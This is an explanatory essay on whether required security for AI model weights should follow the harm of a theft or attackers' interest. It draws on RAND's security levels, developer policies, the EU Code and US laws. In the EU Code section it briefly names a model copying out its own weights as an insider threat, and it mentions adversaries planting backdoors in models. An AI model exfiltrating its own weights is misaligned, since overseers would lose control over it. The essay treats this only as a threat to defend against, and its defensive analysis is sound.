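# Should the required security of AI model weights follow the harm of theft or the interest of attackers?

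## Model weights, attackers and the five security levels

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Whoever holds them can run the model. The weights of the largest language models (systems that write text by predicting which words come next) can take up terabytes, and the companies that train these models try to protect the weights from theft. The required level is the minimum security that a policy, standard or law sets for a model, as distinct from the security its developer chooses. The two main views are that this level should follow the harm a stolen model could do, and that it should follow how strongly states, criminals and competitors want the model.

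### What a thief gains

Training a leading model takes extensive computing power, data and engineering skill. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and, according to RAND, needs only the model's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit) and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture contains much less information than the weights, more employees know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the report's lead author, said that a thief would also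 need some understanding of machine learning, but he considered all of these needs minor next to the cost of producing the weights.

An AI company's other secrets are harder for a thief to use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, compares stolen weights with stolen know-how, such as a new training method. Know-how can help a thief build several generations of models, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Someone with a weight file can run or adapt the model immediately, without further research.

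The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Most people use a leading model through a website or an application programming interface (API), while the model stays on servers that the developer controls. The developer can monitor requests for misuse and train the model to refuse harmful ones. It cannot monitor the thief's requests, because they do not pass through its servers. The thief can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. Google DeepMind (2025) gave as one reason for heightened security that access to the weights allows the removal of most safeguards. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has pointed to a similar loss of control over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because their use is harder to monitor than use through an API or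 a web interface.

### How RAND built its scale

By 2024 several AI companies had published policies that matched a model's capabilities to safety requirements. RAND observed that these policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures and that companies and governments lacked a shared understanding of how much protection a given set of measures would provide. RAND tried to provide that understanding in its report.

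The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior information security staff. Six came from government national security and six from the security industry, four were independent AI experts with experience at frontier organisations, and two were specialists in insider threats. The researchers used these interviews and published material to compile 38 attack vectors, which are methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. They kept a vector if they found evidence of real-world use or if enough experts vouched for it.

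The experts then helped to score how feasible each vector was for five classes of attack operation, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly represents the likelihood that a single operation of that class could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND calls the published scores a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. They are not arithmetic means, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

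These scores largely determined the security level of each measure. A measure against a vector belongs to the lowest level whose matching class of operation scored above 1 on that vector. For example, eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a system that only has to withstand the weaker classes does not need defences against those eight vectors. RAND then adjusted the levels through further rounds of consultation, partly to add backup protection in case one layer failed.

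### The five operational capacities and the five security levels

RAND sorts attack operations into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. Each security level (SL1 to SL5) is defined by the class of operation it can probably stop. The amounts below are upper limits for a single operation.

| Operational capacity | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Matching security level |
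|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation | SL1: can probably stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: can probably stop most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
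| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; or, for an insider, significant access | SL3: can probably stop criminal syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several relevant professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4: can probably stop most standard operations by these institutions |
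| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

The budget rises unevenly along this scale, tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. OC3 groups well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies with disgruntled employees, who may have few technical skills but can already reach the weights. RAND put them together because a robust defence against either kind of attacker takes comparable investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap. Since insiders fall into OC3, a system at SL2 may have no real protection against its own staff.

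For each level, RAND also describes a benchmark system and lists the minimum measures it would expect that system to have. SL4, for instance, adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. RAND words the top level, SL5, more cautiously than the rest. It stated in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of requirements, published on behalf of a cross-industry task force that wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

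The scale is based on structured expert judgement and is better supported at the lower levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be sufficient against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Little public evidence exists to settle this disagreement, because many of the most advanced operations are never revealed. RAND therefore warned that its assessments might underestimate the threat.

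### One attacker can appear in several classes

RAND defines each class on the scale by the kind of operation it covers. It specifies that the class's title is only an intuitive example and that the definition overrides it, so the scale shouldn't be read as a ranking of attackers, with criminals at OC3 and states at OC4 and OC5. For example, a capable hacker group falls under OC2 when it runs an untargeted or low-priority attack, but under OC3 when it puts ten professionals to work on one target for several months.

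The gap is wider for states. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize most highly. Suppose an intelligence service would like a copy of a model but has more urgent targets. It might assign a team and a budget that fit within OC4. If its government later decides that the model could affect the outcome of a war, the service might commit a thousand specialists and several hundred million dollars. The operation would then belong to OC5, even though the service's abilities are the same and only its interest in the weights has grown.

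The scale therefore already includes how much an attacker wants the weights, as priority. The feasibility scores also reflect this, since they account for whether an attacker would be willing to use a vector given its costs and risks. But the experts scored feasibility for model weights in general and did not estimate how much anyone wanted a particular model.

The scores also do not account for the number of attempts. RAND notes that where many operations of the same class are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score for a single operation implies. If ten independent operations each had a one in ten chance, at least one would succeed about 65 per cent of the time. Two models at the same security level may therefore face quite different risks of theft if many groups are trying to steal one and hardly anyone is trying to steal the other.

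### Which model needs which level

RAND's levels do not settle how much security any given model should have. According to the report's conclusion, they help relate security measures to likely outcomes but do not by themselves imply which outcomes anyone should require. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their extension of the scheme as a tool for estimating what protection an organisation would probably need if it wished, or was expected, to protect an asset against an adversary, where someone else specifies the asset and the adversary's capability.

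RAND also left the choice of models to others. It excluded models whose weights are "not deemed critical to secure", and gave a risk to public safety as its only example of why weights might be critical. It called the assessment of large-scale risks to society a nascent field. It suggested that developers might in future apply the measures according to each model's assessed risk, or by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed. The scheme does not cover open-weight models, because guarding particular copies of a file that anyone can download has no value.

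Later documents fill this gap in different ways, and some mix the two views. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect organisations to weigh an asset's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. They also give the example of a company that protects its weights more strongly than its know-how because it judges that adversaries are more likely to target the weights, a reason based on attackers' interest. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation designate the models that need SL5 using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Yet part of their case for SL5 is that states have strong incentives to acquire models that can automate AI research.

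Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties security more closely to harm. The company derives its main capability thresholds from the foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and recommends security levels for models that reach them. Harm thus sets the minimum, though the company says other security considerations may lead it to protect a model more strictly than the framework specifies.

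### Model hazard and attacker interest

Model hazard is the harm to the public that could follow if someone outside the developer's control held the weights. Attacker interest is how strongly states, criminals, rivals or insiders want the weights for any reason, such as profit, military advantage, curiosity or an intention to do harm.

Hazard and interest often rise together. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software could do damage in many hands and would attract both criminals and intelligence services. But hazard and interest can change differently over time. Nevo made this point in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, when Rodriguez asked whether a better model limits the value of stolen weights. He thought the next generation of models mattered to a country seeking an economic advantage, although the theft might still put that country years ahead of where it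 would otherwise have been. If someone could use the stolen model to do something terrible, he thought it made no difference that the developer had a more capable one a few months later.

The distinction also affects how far developers can be left to choose their own security. They have always had a commercial motive to protect what competitors would like to copy. Their motive to prevent harm to the public is weaker because, as Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, companies bear only a fraction of the potential harm when someone compromises their systems.

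**Example – High interest, low hazard**

An airline trains a model that sets its ticket prices. Competitors would pay a great deal for the weights, and an employee with access might be tempted to sell them. A theft could take away much of the airline's advantage, but it seems unlikely to cause serious harm to the public.

**Example – High hazard, low interest**

A small university group trains a model that predicts which mutations would help a virus spread. Few people outside the field have heard of the model. Criminals see no money in it, and states with advanced laboratories have little use for it. But if one skilled person who wanted to start an epidemic obtained it, it could contribute to a great many deaths.

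A rule based on attacker interest would require strong protection for the airline's model and little for the university's, while a rule based on model hazard would require the reverse. Which rule should set the required security level?

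## The case for setting the level by the harm a stolen model could do

On the harm view, the university must protect its virus model strictly, while the airline can decide for itself how to protect its pricing model. The view's premise is that a government needs a reason beyond an organisation's own interests to force it to spend money on security. The usual reason is that a security failure would injure people who had no say in the matter.

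Setting required security by the harm of theft relies on developers' commercial motive to protect models that are valuable but not dangerous. Putting numbers on the two cases shows when that motive is and isn't enough.

**Example – Which organisation needs a rule**

Many people want an airline's model weights, and a €5 million security measure would lower the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the airline €100 million, so the measure would save it €10 million on average. That is more than its price, so the airline would buy it.

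Hardly anyone wants the university's weights, so the same measure lowers the chance of a theft there by only a tenth of a percentage point. A theft would cost the university €1 million, so the measure would save it only €1,000 on average, and the university does not buy it. But if a theft would on average cause €10 billion of harm to the public, the measure would save the public an average of €10 million, twice its price.

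Strict security also takes money and staff time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expected in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that protecting weights from criminal groups and similar attackers would take roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. Researchers may also work more slowly if they need permission to access the weights or must wait for a security team to review their code. A rule that required strict security for every model would slow a good deal of harmless research. The harm view therefore reserves the strictest measures for the models whose theft would hurt the public most.

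### Anthropic's capability thresholds

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025 and which Anthropic has since replaced, remains the clearest statement of the harm view by a developer. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. It said safeguards should be proportional to "the nature and extent of an AI model's risks". Models that posed greater risks would get the most stringent safeguards, and Anthropic would allow itself more flexibility with the others.

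Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. Each standard had a deployment part, which dealt with misuse by the model's users, and a security part, which dealt with theft. The ASL numbers do not exactly match RAND's security levels. The baseline was ASL-2, whose security part aimed to stop most opportunistic attackers. A model needed more than ASL-2 only if it reached one of four capability thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (AI R&D).

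| Threshold | What the model can do | Security standard triggered |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons | ASL-3: protection against theft by non-state attackers |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme that has expert teams | ASL-4 (expected): protection against theft by states |
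| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the progress of AI development | At least ASL-4 |

The weapons thresholds are based on uplift, the increase in what a person or group can do because they have the model. For CBRN-3, Anthropic considered attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. It compared what they could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. The company required ASL-3 at this point because the ability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much. CBRN-4 applied if the model could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

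The link to harm is less direct for AI research, since automating a researcher's work does not in itself injure anyone. Anthropic was concerned that rapid and unpredictable advances could outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. It defined AI R&D-5 as two years' worth of progress in one year, measured in effective training compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, so two years of growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

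Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. If the company could not then meet the ASL-3 security standard, even through interim measures, it would delete the weights. These provisions gave some protection against inconclusive tests, but not against a test that wrongly cleared a dangerous model.

Anthropic also used the harm view to relax a security requirement for models it did not consider dangerous. In 2024 it removed from its ASL-2 security standard a commitment to protect models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Anthropic explained that distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but that models under ASL-2 had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds. The change would have been hard to defend under a rule based on attacker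 interest, because competitors have an obvious motive to distill models.

The policy had no threshold for cyber attacks. Anthropic said that the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated attacks might need stronger safeguards, but it also thought that the defensive use of similar abilities might make those safeguards unnecessary. On this reasoning, the relevant harm is what remains after defenders have used the technology too.

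### How much security for how much harm

Most other developers that have published such policies also start from dangerous capabilities. The AI safety non-profit METR compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found measures for weight security in eleven of them and capability thresholds in nine. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, required no new measures for models with minimal hazardous capabilities. Microsoft gave baseline protection to every model that triggered a risk assessment, and added protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders if the model posed a high risk.

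Developers who agree to set security by potential harm can still choose different levels. According to METR, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security level 2, on a scale in line with RAND's, for models that reached its first CBRN threshold. It recommended level 3 for models that had substantially accelerated AI development and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of its research teams. Anthropic required the same ASL-3 security at its lower weapons threshold and its lower research threshold. Some of the difference may arise because the two companies defined their thresholds differently. But someone also has to judge how much security a given harm deserves, because the harm view does not specify this.

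A developer can at least make its judgement explicit. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) requires SL3 for a model that succeeds half the time on offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. In a later revision, METR (2025) added a second tier for challenges that would take the expert 40 hours and matched it with SL4. METR offered these tiers as illustrations and warned that the measures might not be enough for the risk.

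### The security commitment in the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage systemic risks, which are risks specific to the models' most powerful capabilities that could significantly affect the EU as a whole, for example through harm to public health or safety. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing and following a voluntary code. They may also choose another way to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later.

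*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) bases the duty to protect model weights on systemic risk. Signatories commit to enough cybersecurity to keep the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release at an acceptable level. The commitment does not mention the commercial value of the weights, and it applies until the developer publishes or securely deletes them.

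Each signatory sets a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers that its measures should protect against. The goal has to include:

- non-state external threats, which the chapter defines almost exactly as RAND defines the outside attackers in OC3, with a budget of up to €1 million
- insider threats, meaning hostile operations by people or AI systems that have access to sensitive resources, including a model that copies out its own weights, as well as accidental leaks
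- other expected threat actors.

The list does not name states, but a signatory has to include them if it expects them to attack. The word "expected" therefore gives attacker interest a role in deciding whether a model needs protection from states. The commitment as a whole still rests on harm, and a signatory setting its goal has to consider at least the current and expected capabilities of its models.

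Signatories then adopt measures that meet the goal. Samwald and colleagues list, among others, a register of every device and location that holds the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff who could access unreleased weights, and frequent simulated attacks. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may introduce the required measures in stages as the model becomes more capable. The signatory reports its goal and measures to the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, and explains how far the measures align with standards or guidance such as RAND's report.

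### Marginal harm

A signatory does not have to apply this commitment to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. A model that only equals the best open-weight model still needs protection.

The exemption makes sense in terms of marginal harm, the harm a theft adds beyond what the thief could already do with other available models. If a thief can download a better model for free, stealing a worse one should not make the thief more dangerous. The developer may still lose money or a trade secret, but on the harm view that loss is the developer's concern.

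Marginal harm differs from the uplift that Anthropic measured. Suppose a group planning an attack has a 2 per cent chance of success with the online resources of 2023, a 10 per cent chance with the best open-weight model and an 11 per cent chance with a stolen one. The stolen model's uplift over the resources of 2023 is nine percentage points, but the theft adds only one point to the group's chance with the open-weight model. Anthropic chose a fixed year to see how much risk the current generations of models were creating, which is useful for tracking the risk from AI as a whole. Marginal harm is the better measure for deciding how strictly to guard one model's weights, because it counts only the harm that guarding them can prevent.

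The EU exemption applies this idea rather crudely because it compares the capabilities of two models without specifying a field. A model could be worse than an open-weight model at most tasks but much better at virology, and its theft might then add a great deal of harm. Elsewhere in their chapter, Samwald and colleagues allow signatories to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model only after comparing the two on each systemic risk. The same method would suit the exemption. Signatories also agree to interpret all their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which is a reason not to exempt the virology model.

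Marginal harm can also change suddenly. When someone publishes a more capable model, all less capable models become exempt, even if thieves want them as much as before.

A looser version of the argument could excuse poor security across a whole industry. If ten companies held equally dangerous models and protected them badly, each could claim that a theft of its own model would add little harm, because the thief could go to one of the other nine. The EU exemption rules out this claim, since it only counts models that anyone can already download. Anthropic allowed itself a broader exception. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because this would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government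 to regulate. The EU version is safer, because a badly protected model is still harder to get than a published one, and its developer can still improve the protection.

### Whether a model has a single hazard score

The harm from a theft depends on who takes the weights. A model that guides beginners through making a known chemical weapon would be of little use to a state that already produces that weapon. A model that automates AI research could be very useful to a state with large data centres, but not to a terrorist group that cannot afford to train models. It is therefore unclear which thief's potential harm should set the required level of security.

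Anthropic's thresholds partly answer this objection because they specify whom the model helps. CBRN-3 covers help to people with a basic technical background and CBRN-4 covers help to state programmes, so the two thresholds call for protection against different thieves. Anthropic left some attackers outside the scope of the ASL-3 security standard because the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. In the EU Code, Samwald and colleagues also include the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse a model among the possible sources of systemic risk. A developer can therefore score a model's hazard separately for each kind of holder.

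The alternative is a single score for the worst case, which assumes that the weights reach whoever could do the most damage with them. This is simpler, and it covers the case where the first thief passes the weights on. But it could require very strict security for many models, because it ignores how likely the worst case is. Using several scores would avoid this problem, though it would mean estimating what each kind of attacker could do with the model.

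With either method, the required level of security still depends on harm. What a state could do with a model is separate from how much it wants to own the model. The motivation Samwald and colleagues mention is the motivation to misuse a model, which affects how much harm a theft would cause.

### Whether developers protect what is valuable to them

Developers may not bear most of the loss from a model's theft, though the claim that they will guard valuable models without a rule assumes they do. A theft can also cost a developer's customers and business partners money and harm its home country's economy. Nevo's argument that companies bear only a fraction of the potential harm applies to these losses as well as to catastrophes.

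The earlier example changes if others share the loss. Suppose a theft would cost the airline €40 million and its partners €60 million. The €5 million measure would still save €10 million on average, but only €4 million of that would go to the airline, so it would not buy the measure, even though the measure would save twice its price overall.

A defender of the harm view can accept this and count the partners' €60 million as harm. The rule would then cover the airline too, but at a level suited to a financial loss, well below that for a model that could contribute to an epidemic. Lawmakers already put financial losses and deaths on one scale. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. When signatories of the EU Code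 identify systemic risks, the examples they draw on also include economic security and the concentration of power.

This reply becomes less convincing as the definition of harm broadens. If harm includes a rival state catching up economically or militarily, almost every leading model is hazardous, and how hazardous depends largely on its usefulness to that state. The required level would then largely follow what states want, which is the rule the harm view was supposed to replace. Limiting harm to death, injury and property destruction keeps the two views distinct but leaves the airline's partners unprotected. The harm view is therefore strongest for severe losses that fall mainly on outsiders, and weaker for moderate losses that the developer shares with others.

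Attackers' interest also affects how much harm a security measure can prevent. In both versions of the example, the measure's value depended on how much it lowered the chance of theft, which depends on how many people are trying to steal the weights and how hard they try. If nobody ever tried to steal the university's model or leaked it by accident, the €5 million measure would prevent no harm, however deadly the model was.

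## The case for setting the level by who wants the weights

A government that sets security by attacker interest first asks who is likely to try to steal a model's weights, then requires enough protection to stop them. If intelligence services want a model, it would need protection against them, even if it couldn't help anyone build a weapon.

Three writers have made much of the public case for this approach, all with leading US companies in mind. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to make SL5 achievable. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft SL5 standard, described the threats to data centres and weights in her 2025 talk *Security*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an earlier and more urgent case in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

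All of them cite the harm of theft as well as attacker interest. Nevo wants security ready for "strategic or dangerous capabilities", Thiergart warns that a developer loses control over who uses a stolen model and for what, and Aschenbrenner mentions terrorists. But each gives some reasons that would apply even to a model with no dangerous abilities.

### Security against the attackers who will come

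Anyone who chooses one of RAND's security levels makes an assumption about who will attack, even if they were only thinking about harm. Nevo criticises Google DeepMind for recommending only SL2 in 2025 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event, although SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. If they would try to steal such a model, the company chose too low a level even though it recognised the danger.

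Some people go further and claim that security too weak to stop the most capable expected attacker protects nothing. Simple figures show that this is partly right but overstated.

**Example – A level between two attackers**

Suppose a criminal group and a state each make one independent attempt to steal a model. At SL2, the criminals have a 30 per cent chance of success and the state 90 per cent. At SL3, the chances are 5 and 85 per cent, and at SL4, 1 and 20 per cent.

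The chance that at least one of them gets the weights is 93 per cent at SL2, 86 per cent at SL3 and 21 per cent at SL4.

A company that only wants to prevent anyone from stealing the weights gains little from SL3 here, because the state will probably take them anyway. But SL3 cuts the criminals' chance of stealing them to a sixth of what it was. That is a large benefit if the criminals would do most of the damage and the state doesn't let the weights spread. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, likewise holds that a company's security level matters even if it could not withstand the top state operations. Thiergart also sees some value in partial protection, since it makes attacks more expensive.

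Aschenbrenner would raise the required security as attackers' interest grows. In 2024 he thought the Chinese government had probably not yet understood the importance of advanced AI and was not making its most extreme efforts to steal it. Companies could therefore start with protection against ordinary economic espionage, which he thought they could probably manage alone. He expected China to commit billions of dollars and thousands of people to the effort later. By then companies would need data centres disconnected from outside networks, security clearances for researchers and a good deal of government help.

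### What a state gains from a harmless model

A model that is useless for building weapons can still write software, analyse intelligence reports or help design better aircraft. Nevo supports this argument with figures on how much the US economy and government already depend on AI. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could raise global output by 7 per cent over a decade. He also notes that the value of AI-related federal contracts rose by almost 1,200 per cent in a year, to $4.6 billion, and that Google and Microsoft have said AI writes as much as 30 per cent of their code.

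These figures show that AI is valuable, but they do not measure what a state would gain by stealing one model. The owner still has the model after the theft, and the thief needs computing power and capable companies to use it. The gain also lasts only until the thief could have had a similar model without stealing one.

**Example – A harmless model with strategic value**

A developer trains a model that designs and checks software far better than any other. Tests show that it gives no useful help with weapons. A rival state steals the weights and shares them with its arms manufacturers and technology companies.

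The state would have needed 18 months to train an equally good model. The theft saves it the cost of training and gives it such a model 18 months sooner. If training would have taken only two months, the theft would have been worth much less.

Aschenbrenner was most worried about the theft of a model that could do the work of AI researchers. A country that was far behind could run many copies, speed up its research and catch up. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 without knowing how OpenAI had made it would not help China much, and he thought that research secrets needed protection sooner than weights did.

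Anthropic already required stronger security for models that could automate AI research, so a harm-based policy can cover the case that worried Aschenbrenner most. This weakens the strategic argument for abandoning the harm view. The strategic argument would make the greatest difference for less capable models, whose weights he thought mattered least. Nevo's argument is broader, because he is also concerned about systems that the economy and the armed forces depend on.

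Thiergart adds that a state may want access to the weights for reasons other than copying them. If China's models matched the best American ones, it would gain little from stealing the American models but might gain a great deal from sabotaging them. She thinks this incentive would rise steeply once both countries used AI to do much of their AI research, because a country set back by weeks or months might then never make up the lost time. Nevo gives the example of an adversary that plants a backdoor, a hidden way to control or disable a system, and saves it for wartime. A rule based only on the value of a copy could lower the required security level just as sabotage became more attractive. Thiergart acknowledges that nobody knows how long a country would take to recover from sabotage.

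### Abilities that the developer's tests missed

A developer tests a model for a limited time with the tools then available, whereas a thief can keep the file for years, remove its safety training, train it further on specialised data and connect it to tools that did not exist during testing. If someone discovers a dangerous use while the developer holds the only copy, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall a stolen copy.

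Attacker interest matters because a determined thief is more likely to find what the tests missed. An intelligence service could assign hundreds of specialists to the model, while a student who stole it out of curiosity might try only a few things.

The size of this risk depends on how often tests miss something. Suppose they overlook a dangerous ability in one model out of 20. If a developer clears 20 models, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the chance is about 2 per cent. Thiergart warns about the loss of safeguards and control but does not estimate how often a thief would discover new abilities.

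A supporter of the harm view can accept this argument, since the reason for stricter security is still a possible harm. The developer could leave a margin for error, as Anthropic did when it required evidence that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. The argument also applies mainly to general-purpose models. The airline's pricing model is unlikely to become useful for virology, however long a thief works on it.

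### Predicting interest before training

A developer can't fully test a model for dangerous abilities until training is done. But it usually knows much earlier that it is trying to build one of the most capable models in the world, and it can expect states to want such a model. If the strongest security takes years to build, a developer that waits for test results may start too late.

To address this problem, Nevo wants the US government to create "optionality", his term for having the tools for SL5 ready before anyone has decided which models need them. The work would cover hardware, software, staff, facilities and joint security operations, including quarterly simulated attacks led by US security agencies. Small prototype data centres could also take in models whose importance became clear only after training. Nevo leaves open whether a government should later require companies to use these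 tools, pay them to do so or let them choose.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) shows how a law can use a test that developers can apply in advance. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's public collection of AI laws and policies as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. State officials who review these definitions have to consider whether developers can apply them before training begins and whether outsiders can verify the result.

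But computing power and revenue are signs of a model's size, and a very large model may be dangerous as well as attractive to attackers. The early answer is therefore an advantage of using a simple measure, and someone who wanted to set security by harm could use the same measure.

It is also easier to predict that a state will want a model than how much it will want it. Aschenbrenner expected AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency, partly because he thought AI able to do most human intellectual work could arrive in 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind that date. States will probably have some interest in a leading model whenever such AI arrives, but the priority they give it could change quickly.

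### Official texts on unreleased weights

Governments began seeking protection for weights before most of these arguments were published. Several companies made commitments to the US government in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). A year later, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). The US government then published its AI strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), and California enacted SB 53.

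| Text | Relevant wording | Ground for protection |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Companies will treat unreleased weights "as core intellectual property for their business" | Mainly value |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies will protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and use security controls to keep severe risks within set limits | Both |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | The government should address security risks to American AI "companies, talent, intellectual property, and systems" | Value |
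| SB 53 (2025) | Developers must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" in a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Harm |

A developer may hold back a model because it is dangerous, valuable or unfinished, so the word "unreleased" is not enough to establish why a text calls for security. The rest of the wording shows what each text is meant to protect.

In 2023 the companies promised to limit access to model weights to staff who needed it, and to guard against insider threats as they would for their most valuable trade secrets. This ties part of the commitment to each company's existing practice, so a company that protected its trade secrets badly could protect its weights just as badly and still claim to comply. The introduction mentions misuse and national security, but the commitment applied to generative models more powerful than any then released, whether or not they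 were dangerous. Eight more companies accepted the same approach that September, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

The Seoul signatories listed weight security among current best practices, without linking it to any danger. They also promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to explain how measures such as weight security would keep each model within those thresholds. Since the signatories came from the United States, China, South Korea, France and other countries, they could hardly have agreed to protect one country's lead.

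The Action Plan is more openly about national advantage. Its introduction, which the think tank CNAS reprinted in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), promises economic and military benefits to whichever country has the largest AI industry. The plan also calls for data centres that can resist the most capable states, but these are for military and intelligence agencies to process sensitive data. It encourages companies to publish open-weight models because wide use of American models abroad would have "geostrategic value", but leaves the decision to the developer.

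SB 53 has the clearest harm condition, counting theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that learned a foreign state had copied its weights would therefore not have to report the theft as such an incident until someone was hurt. None of the four texts sets a required security level on a scale like RAND's.

US measures in 2026 have continued to mix the two grounds. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to certain models. The law-firm summary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, on Mondaq, explains that the government will choose these models by their ability to carry out cyber attacks, which is a test of hazard. In return, developers will receive protection for their intellectual property, including safeguards for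 weights that officials have not yet specified. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October.

A federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), would remove the injury condition that California adopted. Any unauthorised access to a covered model's weights, or theft of them, would be a critical safety incident. This fits both views, since a regulator concerned with harm would want to hear about a theft before anyone misused the model, and one concerned with national advantage would want to know that a rival had obtained it.

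### Public rules and private property

The main objection to the attacker view is that it would use public rules to protect private property, which owners already have a commercial motive to guard. Taxpayers may also have to contribute. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to need tens of billions of dollars in funding, and he wants the government to own them. US developers can also generally publish their weights, which makes it harder to argue that the public needs the weights to stay secret.

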